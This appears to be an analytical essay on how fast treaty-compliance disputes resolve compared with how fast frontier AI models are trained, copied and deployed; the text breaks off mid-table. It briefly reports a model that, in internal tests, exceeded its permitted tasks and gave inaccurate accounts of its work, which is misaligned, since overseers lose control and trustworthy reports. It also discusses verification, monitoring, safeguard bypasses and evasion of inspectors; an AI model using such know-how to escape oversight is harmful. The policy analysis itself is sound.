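# Arms control compliance disputes and the speed of AI development

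## What is being compared, and the terms needed

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement under which Washington and Moscow gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States left the treaty over that accusation in August 2019, five years later. An AI company can train a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given date) in months, and anyone who gets hold of the finished model can copy it in hours. If states ever agree to limit AI development, they will sooner or later suspect each other of cheating, as the parties to arms control treaties have. A cheater could finish a forbidden model, and perhaps spread it, while the other parties were still arguing over whether it had broken the agreement.

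The two numbers measure different things, though. Five years is how long one government took to act on a public charge, while a few months is how long a violator might need. Slow enforcement does little harm if the violation is even slower, so a fair comparison needs to include how fast the violator moves and how fast everyone else responds for both technologies.

### The five stages of a compliance dispute

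A compliance dispute is the whole course of a suspected treaty violation, from the first evidence through accusation and denial to a response, or to no response at all. Any such dispute divides into five stages:

1. **Activity begins.** A party starts doing something that the agreement prohibits.
2. **Detection.** Another party obtains credible evidence of it.
3. **Accusation and consultation.** The party with the evidence raises the matter, in private or in public. The accused party usually denies it, and the two argue in whatever forum the agreement provides.
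4. **Formal finding.** A government or an international body declares officially that a violation has occurred.
5. **Response.** Some party takes a measure against the violation, such as sanctions, a matching build-up, withdrawal from the agreement or the use of force.

The detection lag is the time from stage one to stage two. The response time is the time from stage two to a measure that stops or offsets the violation. It includes the arguing in stages three and four, and it does not end with a protest that changes nothing.

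Under these definitions, the five years of the INF dispute, from the public accusation to the American exit, leave out the detection lag and the period when the United States had evidence but had not yet gone public. Disputes also skip stages. A government can retaliate without any formal finding, or publish a finding every year and never act on it. Stage two is the hardest to date, because intelligence agencies seldom announce when they became convinced, and evidence that convinces one government may not convince its allies.

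Detection of a violation often begins with national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, used without the inspected state's help. Some treaties also allow challenge inspections, which one party can demand at short notice at a site where it suspects a violation. Late in a dispute, a snapback procedure automatically restores suspended sanctions unless a vote keeps them suspended, so the accusers don't need a majority to punish the accused state.

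Breakout time is the time a party would need to reach a prohibited capability from its permitted position if it started now. Timely warning is evidence of a violation that arrives early enough for a response to deny the violator the benefit of the violation, and even conclusive evidence can arrive too late for that.

### What an AI agreement would have to control

A training run is the continuous computation that produces an AI model from data. The model makes a prediction about a piece of the data, the software measures the error and adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, to reduce it, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. The trained model is the file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it, even if they could not have trained it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable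 drive. An open-weight model is one whose developer has put the file online for anyone to download.

Compute means either computing power or the amount of calculation a job uses. The amount is measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. A chip two and a half times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

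These quantities combine by multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × time

For example, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, perform roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Twice as many chips would do the same work in about 45 days if the software kept them equally busy. The length of a training run is therefore partly a choice, and a party in a hurry can shorten it by using more chips.

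An agreement could prohibit several different things, and the choice affects where the time pressure falls. The simplest rule to write down is a ceiling on training compute. The European Union's AI Act already contains a compute threshold. Developers whose models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train generally have extra duties, though they may still train them. If a treaty instead banned runs above 10^26 FLOP, the run in the example above would be lawful for about its first month and unlawful for the other two. Unless the treaty also required developers to announce a run's planned size, stage one would begin partway through a run that nobody had grounds to object to when it started.

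A second possibility is a ban on undeclared data centres. The parties would list every site above a certain number of chips, and an unlisted one would be a violation whatever went on inside. The prohibited activity could start with construction, long before any training, so the parties could look for it with national technical means. A covert project, meaning an AI development effort hidden from the other parties to an agreement, would probably have to break this rule before it broke a compute ceiling.

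The parties could also forbid certain releases, such as publishing the weights of models above some level of capability. The detection lag would then be close to zero, because the release would be visible to everyone. Responding would be the difficult part, because a release can't be undone once others have downloaded the weights.

### No binding limit at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding treaty limits frontier AI in any of these ways. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have agreed to talk. In its fact sheet on the September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication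 channel, oppose tolls* (2026) quotes the fact sheet, which says the two countries "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but on the same day Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

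Neither government has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also speaking to VOA, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion piece in The Tribune, contrasts this with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which worked because both sides understood what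 a nuclear incident looked like.

Even a well-defined incident channel would differ from a compliance procedure. A government would use the channel to warn of an accident, or to ask about one, when both sides want to avoid a misunderstanding. In a compliance dispute, one side accuses the other of something the accused would rather hide. The channel might carry some of the consultation in stage three, but the two countries have not yet prohibited anything, so there is no violation to detect or answer.

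The November meetings changed this very little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has held the AI talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, set out his aims in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and he repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerts. The channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

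Trump and Xi then met on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI to always remain under human control. The account doesn't mention the dialogue or the channel. The two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their relationship as a whole, but according to Daily Sabah's *Trump hails Xi summit as China quietly gains the upper hand*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry gave no timetable or specific commitments for it. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and that they "didn't get into the definition". The headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)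 calls this an agreement, which is more than the quoted words support.

The closest thing to a new commitment concerns the military use of AI. Bessent told CNBC after the trip that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that the technology should have no autonomy in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA reported that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Anyone alleging a violation would first have to establish what was promised. In any case, the understanding would restrain the use of AI systems, not the training of more capable ones.

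Neither government appears to have announced since then that the incident channel has opened. The politics are also discouraging. At the APEC summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. Guo Shan, a Hutong Research economist interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thought the chance of AI safety talks had probably shrunk after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

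That dispute over chips has produced legally binding rules, but the US wrote them alone. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls. Overseas data centres that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users before they can obtain advanced American chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Inspectors under an AI treaty would want much the same information. China has not consented to the rule, and CNA reported that its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

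Other governments want something broader. In September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which proposes mandatory testing, mutual reporting of serious incidents and a possible UN body, loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to set standards and verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign, according to The Tribune. Britain, which also did not sign, takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in December. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a "pact" on common AI standards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. Few people know what form the pact would take, and it would need American and Chinese approval.

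### Evidence without a precedent

There is no AI treaty, and so no AI compliance disputes to study, so any answer has to come from indirect evidence. Theory can specify the conditions under which a response arrives in time, but not how long anything takes. Case histories of nuclear, missile and other treaties provide durations, but for violations that differ from a training run in almost every physical respect. Treaty texts set how soon inspectors are allowed to arrive, though in practice they may come much later or not at all. Researchers have measured how long companies take to train models and how fast the models spread, but those companies were not hiding from inspectors, which would slow a violator down, or racing to finish before a response, which might speed it up. Calculations of breakout time and estimates of how long a secret project could stay hidden address the violator directly,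 but they rest on assumptions that nobody has been able to test. The AI incidents of 2026 provide real dates for detection and response, though no treaty was involved. No state has tried the newer proposals for faster enforcement. Theory has to come first because it identifies what each duration should be compared with to judge whether it is fast or slow.

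## Theory: when enforcement comes in time

The idea that a warning is only useful if it leaves time to act dates from the first year of the nuclear age. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson how the world might control atomic energy. In March the committee's five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, responded with *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). They wanted any plan to provide "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" if a nation took steps towards atomic warfare, early enough for other nations to respond.

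The consultants did not believe that inspectors could supply such signals while nations ran their own nuclear plants. Making fuel and making bombs involve much the same work, so inspectors would have to look for bad faith inside lawful facilities. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, and inspectors would still struggle to recognise a plant built on an unfamiliar principle. The consultants proposed giving every dangerous activity to an international authority. A nation that carried out any of these activities itself would then break the rules, whatever purpose it claimed, and the violation would begin at an early and visible step.

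Bernard Baruch took a version of this plan to the United Nations in June and added penalties for violations. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, while a country that seized one of the authority's plants might need 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. That left little time for the Security Council to argue, and any of the five great powers could veto a penalty there, even one against itself. Baruch wanted no veto in such cases, because "the bomb does not wait upon debate". Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the five powers still have their veto.

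The strategist Fred Iklé doubted Baruch's assumption that governments would punish a violator once the rules let them. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum, he argued that the risk of detection does not deter anyone who expects the gains from cheating to outweigh the consequences. He put the problem to a wider audience in *After Detection – What?* (1961). Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, quotes Iklé's warning that a nation may still cheat "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

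Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which return the injured country to the military position it held before the treaty, from punitive measures that go further. If the injured country only restores the balance, a cheater loses nothing by getting caught and gains something if it escapes notice. Punishment deters better, but the injured country has to pay for more weapons and risk a faster arms race.

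Paul Nitze, Ronald Reagan's arms control adviser, faced the same problem in 1987, when critics of the new INF Treaty worried about hidden missiles. In an address that December, which is in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), he defined effective verification as the ability to detect militarily significant violations "in time to respond as necessary". He admitted that the Soviet Union could probably hide a missile. But it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, so he thought they would never become a usable force. Putting an AI model to use takes much less visible work, because the chips that run it can sit in a lawful data centre.

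### The timing condition

These arguments reduce to one inequality. Enforcement comes in time if

detection lag + time to confirm + time to decide + time to respond < time from the start of the violation to the point of no return

The response time is the sum of the three terms after the detection lag. The point of no return is the moment after which no measure can keep the violator from benefiting from the violation, and it is harder to identify for an AI model than for a bomb.

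Both sides influence the detection lag: the violator hides, while the other parties pay for satellites, informants and inspectors. Confirmation means strengthening credible evidence until it convinces everyone who has to act on it. The accused party has a lot of control over how long this takes, because it can open a suspected site tomorrow or refuse for a year. The decision lies with the accusing government, its allies and any international body whose consent the treaty requires. Baruch's proposal on the veto would have shortened this stage. The time to respond runs from the decision until the measure takes effect, and it varies widely. An air strike might take hours. An export ban can be signed quickly, but the violator may be able to carry on for years with the chips it already has.

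On the other side of the inequality, the violator decides how fast to move, and can gain time by preparing in secret or adding chips. The treaty's drafters also have some influence, because they decide how close to the prohibited capability a party may lawfully come.

Suppose that detection takes two months, confirmation three, the decision two and the response three, for a total of ten months. A response to Baruch's seized plant would arrive with two months to spare, but a response to a 90-day training run would arrive seven months after the run had finished. Even if detection were instant, the other three steps would take eight months. When those steps alone take longer than the time available, better sensors aren't enough, and the parties have to act faster or define the violation as starting earlier.

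The consultants of 1946 chose an earlier start, and an AI treaty could do the same by banning undeclared data centres. If a covert project needed a year to build its data centre and three months to train the model, the other parties would have 15 months to respond instead of three, and the ten-month process would be fast enough. They would gain this time only if the violator needed a new site. If it trained a prohibited model in a declared data centre, they would still have three months.

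In a real dispute, the accusers seldom know when the violation began, so they can't tell how much time remains. They can save time by overlapping the steps, for example by drafting sanctions while inspectors are still working.

### Why good evidence does not bring a quick response

Publishing evidence may reveal how a government obtained it, and the accused party can then find an informant or move the activity out of a satellite's view. The government therefore has a reason to release as little as possible, while everyone it wants to convince asks for more. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the United States began raising its concerns with Russia in 2013 but released the Russian designation of the missile only in late 2017. Protecting sources is a plausible reason for the delay, though there may also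 have been diplomatic reasons.

The accused party gains from every month of argument if the prohibited work continues. It can prolong the argument by denying the charge, questioning the evidence, making a counter-accusation or offering talks about procedure. A commentary from CSIS, the Washington think tank, describes the same tactic outside treaties, where states that operate covertly create just enough uncertainty to delay an accusation. Law-abiding governments are reluctant to name a culprit without proof, and by the time they have it, the situation has changed.

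Allies also take time to persuade, sometimes with good reason. Roberts recalls the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia and failed to convince many of its friends. The Clinton administration had similar trouble over a pharmaceutical plant it bombed in Sudan. Roberts suspects that some governments also find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join in sanctions. Governments' interest in a violation also depends heavily on who is in danger. Middle Eastern parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's.

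Finally, the accuser may value the treaty more than it resents the violation. A speaker at a U.S. House hearing during the 116th Congress (2019–2021) argued that violations of the INF Treaty were easier to expose and reverse from inside the treaty than from outside it. A government that takes this view will try another round of consultation before it withdraws, which can be sensible but adds to the response time.

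### The price of acting on weaker evidence

A government could save months by acting on weaker evidence, and it would then accuse more innocent parties. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how many more:

share of accusations that are correct = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, the share of investigated cases that are violations; h is the share of violations that set off the alarm; and f is the share of innocent cases that set it off.

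In an example with invented numbers, a government conducts 1,000 investigations of suspicious data centres. After one month, its evidence flags 90% of real violations and 10% of innocent sites. After six months, stronger evidence confirms 80% of real violations and wrongly implicates 1% of innocent sites.

| Base rate | Government acts after | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share that are false |
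| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 month | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10% | 6 months | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 month | 9 | 99 | 92% |
| 1% | 6 months | 8 | 10 | 55% |

If 10% of sites are violating, acting early saves five months but raises the share of accusations that are false from one in ten to one in two. If violations are rarer, most accusations are false even after six months, because innocent sites far outnumber guilty ones.

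A deadline can make the patient government do worse, even though it looks better in the table. Suppose that the point of no return is four months after the violation starts, that each investigation opens when the violation does, and that deciding and responding take two months in total. The government that acts after one month finishes in month three, in time for all 90 of its correct accusations. The patient government finishes in month eight, so its response comes too late in all 80 cases where its accusation is correct.

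Whether the early accusations are worth making depends on how much harm an unanswered violation does compared with a false accusation. At a base rate of 10%, each violation stopped comes with one false accusation, so the violation has to be more harmful than the false accusation. At 1%, there are 11 false accusations for each violation stopped, so the violation has to be more than 11 times as harmful as a false accusation. A government can reduce the harm of false accusations by starting with a mild measure. An innocent party loses much less from a demand for an inspection than from sanctions, so a government can demand an inspection on weaker evidence.

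False accusations also slow later disputes. According to Roberts, many American allies concluded after Yellow Rain that they could not trust the United States to handle evidence accurately. A government with that reputation needs longer to confirm its next case.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

More access for inspectors would shorten the detection lag and provide better evidence sooner. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted by Lamberth and Scharre in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that states rarely grant it because the transparency that shows a state is complying can also expose weaknesses that its rival could exploit in an arms race or a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reassures the inspecting side and is still safe for the inspected one. A treaty that has to catch violations within weeks needs more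 access than one that can wait for years, so a level that works for both sides is harder to find.

Governments that call for verification can also be reluctant to accept intrusive inspections themselves. Nitze said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, but that the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have such access on American soil.

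*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on the website War on the Rocks, applies the trade-off to AI. Its test case is a US-Chinese agreement that would require both countries to declare and monitor every training run above a certain amount of compute. Large data centres are easy to see, but the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm the size of a run, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

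Daley mainly argues that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts the data it shares, which leaves the other side less sure of its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of espionage. Better AI tools speed up the cycle, because software that can spot a forbidden run in routine reports can also infer a laboratory's development schedule from them.

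This argument concerns a regime that nobody has built, and the Cold War gives some reason to think the cycle can be overcome. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same fears and still accepted on-site inspections in the INF Treaty. However, that treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding a single one would prove a violation. Nitze expected the next treaty, START, to need more intrusive inspections because it would limit the number of weapons instead of banning them. A ceiling on training compute resembles START in this respect.

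Daley proposes monitoring systems that reveal compliance and as little else as possible, though he says it is conjecture whether they could withstand a hostile state. He is more confident about timing. A regime that finds a prohibited training run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", so he wants checks during training, a rapid challenge process and penalties agreed in advance.

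### Deterrence without certain detection

Verification can be imperfect and still prevent cheating, because a potential violator has to consider the chance of getting caught. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), a technical report on short-notice inspections, models deterrence as a product of the probability of detection and the value that the evader places on cheating. A simplified version shows what timing adds. Let G be the violator's gain, L its penalty and p the probability that the others catch it. If they catch it in time, it loses the gain and pays the penalty, so cheating pays on average when

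(1 − p) × G > p × L

If they catch it too late, it pays the penalty but keeps the gain, and cheating pays when

G > p × L

If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to exceed the gain when detection is timely and twice the gain when it is late. If the chance is 90%, a penalty of just over a ninth of the gain is enough when detection is timely, but when it is late the penalty still has to exceed the gain by 11%. Iklé's objection to purely restorative measures also applies here, because they set the penalty, L, to zero, and cheating is then worthwhile whenever detection is less than certain.

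Combining several imperfect methods can raise p. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) borrows the 1946 standard of early and reliable warning and reviews ten methods, including satellite images, energy monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections. None is foolproof, but one can catch violations that another misses. Three independent methods that each catch 40% of violations would together catch 78%. False alarms would also increase. If each method flagged 5% of innocent sites, the three together would flag 14%. The methods may not be independent, since a small underground site could evade several at once.

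The historical evidence on deterrence is hard to interpret, because violations that nobody attempted leave no record. *The Verification Issue*, a Soviet-era critique from the Heritage Foundation, claimed that the prospect of detection had not deterred Soviet violations and that many were militarily significant. Roberts agrees that some states sign agreements intending to cheat, but notes that the United States joined more than 30 arms control measures in the four decades after Iklé wrote, and that many states complied with much of what they had signed.

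Deterrence is weakest when a violator has the most to gain. Daley allows that a big enough lead in frontier AI might give its owner a lasting and decisive advantage. G would then be enormous, so deterrence would require a large L. But a violator that had already secured the lead might be so strong that the penalty would do it little harm, which would make L small.

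## Theory: at what point an AI violation cannot be undone

An AI project passes several points after which a response might come too late. A violator first acquires chips, then starts training, then produces the finished weights. After that, someone may copy or steal the weights, publish them, or use the model to build its successor, and the model may act outside its developer's control. The order can vary. A spy can steal weights before training ends, and a company can use a model for research without releasing it.

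### Chips and unfinished runs

Secretly acquired chips are the easiest violation to reverse, because chips are physical and the violator can hand them over for inspectors to count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech inspection method in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for hidden data centres, because the supply chain is narrow. To verify that a violator has surrendered everything, inspectors would compare their count with the number of chips factories made and shipped.

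A developer can also stop a training run and restart it later. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It held back certain larger runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

A violator could pause a training run while inspectors are present and resume it after they leave, because developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights, throughout a run. If inspectors halt a 90-day run on day 80, the violator may still have a checkpoint with eight-ninths of the training done and would need only ten more days on the same number of chips to finish.

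Inspectors therefore have to check that the run has not resumed. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and inspectors verify the entries, for example by re-running some of the jobs at a site that both sides trust. The data centre then has to show that too little unexplained chip time remains for a violation. Suppose the halted run used 100,000 chips and needs another million chip-days to finish. If inspectors cannot explain 1% of those chips' activity over a year, the gap is 365,000 chip-days, which is too little to finish the run. A gap of 3% would be enough. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult, partly because rival states would need a computing site they both trust. The method also does not cover chips at undeclared sites.

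### Finished weights and the deletion problem

Inspectors can watch a violator destroy a missile, but they can't remove what its engineers learned from the test flights. A violator can also destroy a trained model's weights under observation, by wiping or shredding the drives. Unlike a missile, though, weights can be copied in an afternoon. If someone removes plutonium from a store, inspectors might find a shortfall, but copying a file leaves the original intact, so there is no shortfall to find.

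Proving deletion means proving that no copy exists anywhere. If ten people had access to the weights, and each independently had a 5% chance of having kept a copy, the chance that no copy survives would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 50 people, it would be about 8%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the more worrying case in which the government orders someone to keep a copy.

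Evidence of deletion would have to be indirect. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, which could include claims of deletion. They also suggest using strong security to prevent weights from leaving a data centre, and then monitoring that data centre closely. Such security would help a great deal if it were in place before training finished, because inspectors who arrive afterwards can't know whether any weights have already left.

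If a model has been stolen, a violator can delete every copy it has and still not reverse the violation, because the thief may still have one. OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, during development. A thief who takes an encrypted file also needs the key to use it. Encryption doesn't help against a violator that hides a copy of its own model, since it already has the key.

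Even if a violator deletes the model completely, it keeps its data, its software and its knowledge of what worked, which are the equivalent of the knowledge gained from a missile test. It can train the model again, and the second attempt may take less time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training time needed to match the prediction accuracy of GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. If a frontier model improved at the same rate, a 90-day training run would take about 35 days on the same chips a year later. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the rate may not apply to frontier models, but it suggests that deletion delays a violator by less time than the original training took.

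### Is the end of training the real deadline?

One argument is that a violation cannot be undone once training ends. During training, the violator depends on tens of thousands of chips that draw a lot of power for weeks or months, in one data centre or several linked ones. Other parties can look for the chips, cut off their supplies or, in the extreme case, attack them. When training ends, everything the violator gained fits on a portable drive, and no one can establish how many copies exist. From then on, enforcement can punish the violator but can no longer deny it the model. Daley therefore wants checks during training.

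A file of weights does nothing until someone runs it, and running it at scale takes many chips for as long as the use continues. The number of chips can be roughly estimated. Running a model takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, the word fragment in which models read and write. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so an H100 chip at 20% of its peak speed produces about 100 tokens per second. If one copy of the model doing continuous work needs 50 tokens per second, each chip supports two copies, and a workforce of 100,000 copies needs 50,000 chips. A violator that loses most of its chips also loses most of this workforce, even if it keeps the weights.

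By the same calculation, the reply fails if a few copies of the model are enough to cause the harm, for example because it can design a pathogen or break into a power grid. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips can hold the model's terabyte of weights and run about 26 copies, or more if the model uses only some of its weights for each token, as many recent models do. No plausible inspection regime would reliably find 13 chips, so in that case the end of training is the deadline. There is more time if the harm comes from replacing a large part of an economy's or an army's skilled labour, and the damage then grows with every month of use.

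Limiting use after training also requires the other parties to know where the chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how to check compliance with rules for large-scale AI, notes that knowing where AI computing clusters are could inform enforcement. A register of chips drawn up to prevent violations would therefore also help the parties limit a violation that had already happened, by removing the chips or, as some proposals would allow, destroying them.

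Distinguishing a forbidden model from a permitted one is harder. Much verification research focuses on distinguishing training from inference (running a finished model), so that the parties can ban large training runs and leave ordinary use alone. One method Scher and Thiergart favour would restrict how much data can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still generate text efficiently but could not take part efficiently in a larger training run. However, a forbidden model that was already trained would run on those chips as well as a permitted one. To catch it, inspectors would have to know about all inference and check which model was running, which Scher and Thiergart call difficult.

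### Published weights and hosted models

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible act, because taking the file down doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Nobody could verify a recall, because nobody has a list of who holds a copy. Limits on chips also help less than they do against a single violator, since the model's users may be scattered across thousands of businesses and universities that have lawful chips.

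A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Scher and colleagues estimate that two open-weight models exceeded the higher threshold, with DeepSeek-R1 taking about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The treaty could forbid anyone to train another model with that much compute, but it could not withdraw these two, because their weights are already public. Open-weight models tend to trail the most capable closed ones, though the capabilities they spread could still exceed a treaty's limit.

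Hosted models are different because their users send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the weights. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the order concerned a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and disputed that the method justified a recall. It still complied, and suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By the next day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that access was off for all customers.

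The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A hosted model with hundreds of millions of users can therefore disappear from public use within about a day. It can return just as easily, because Anthropic kept the weights. Anthropic was also under the government's jurisdiction and obeyed at once, whereas a state hiding a forbidden model would have no reason to obey.

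In September, OpenAI stopped one step earlier, when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The public never had access, so there was nothing to recall. Seven weeks later the company launched a newer version, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its model for the hardest projects.

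Neither case involved deletion, and a ban on release would not have stopped the developers from using the models themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats use by the company's own employees as a separate stage before release. A violator seeking a military or research advantage could stay at that stage indefinitely.

### Models that help build their successors

Of the internal uses of a forbidden model, research matters most for timing. If the model speeds up work on the next one, the violator's advantage may grow while the other parties deliberate, and taking away the first model would no longer remove that advantage. The violator would have to delete the successors too, and even then it would keep any better training methods the models had helped find. Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as training for this reason, and would check compliance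 partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

The companies' own evidence suggests that AI is doing more of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly help to improve their successors. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. It is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists the tests behind the rating, which include finding the causes of failed experiments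 and speeding up the training of a small language model. He thinks the tests are too few to give a great picture alone, but good enough when combined with experience from internal use.

Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. In their model, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of training compute if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%. They estimate that this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model performance, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents arrived is 9%, and they see evidence that it has been rising.

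These findings conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic measured the share of work that AI leads, which can rise quickly without speeding up research much if experiments still have to wait for chips. Pachocki was talking about where the current pace leads, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They stress that their data and model are very uncertain, and ask companies to publish better figures, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces.

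The threshold matters for enforcement because it determines what happens to a lead when neither side adds chips or researchers. In an invented example, two projects have the same fixed resources and one is six months ahead. Each improves its algorithmic efficiency, A, at a monthly rate of 0.1 × A^E, where E is the strength of the feedback. The follower starts at A = 1.

| Strength of feedback (E) | Leader's efficiency relative to follower's, at the start | The same ratio 12 months later |
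| --- | --- | --- |
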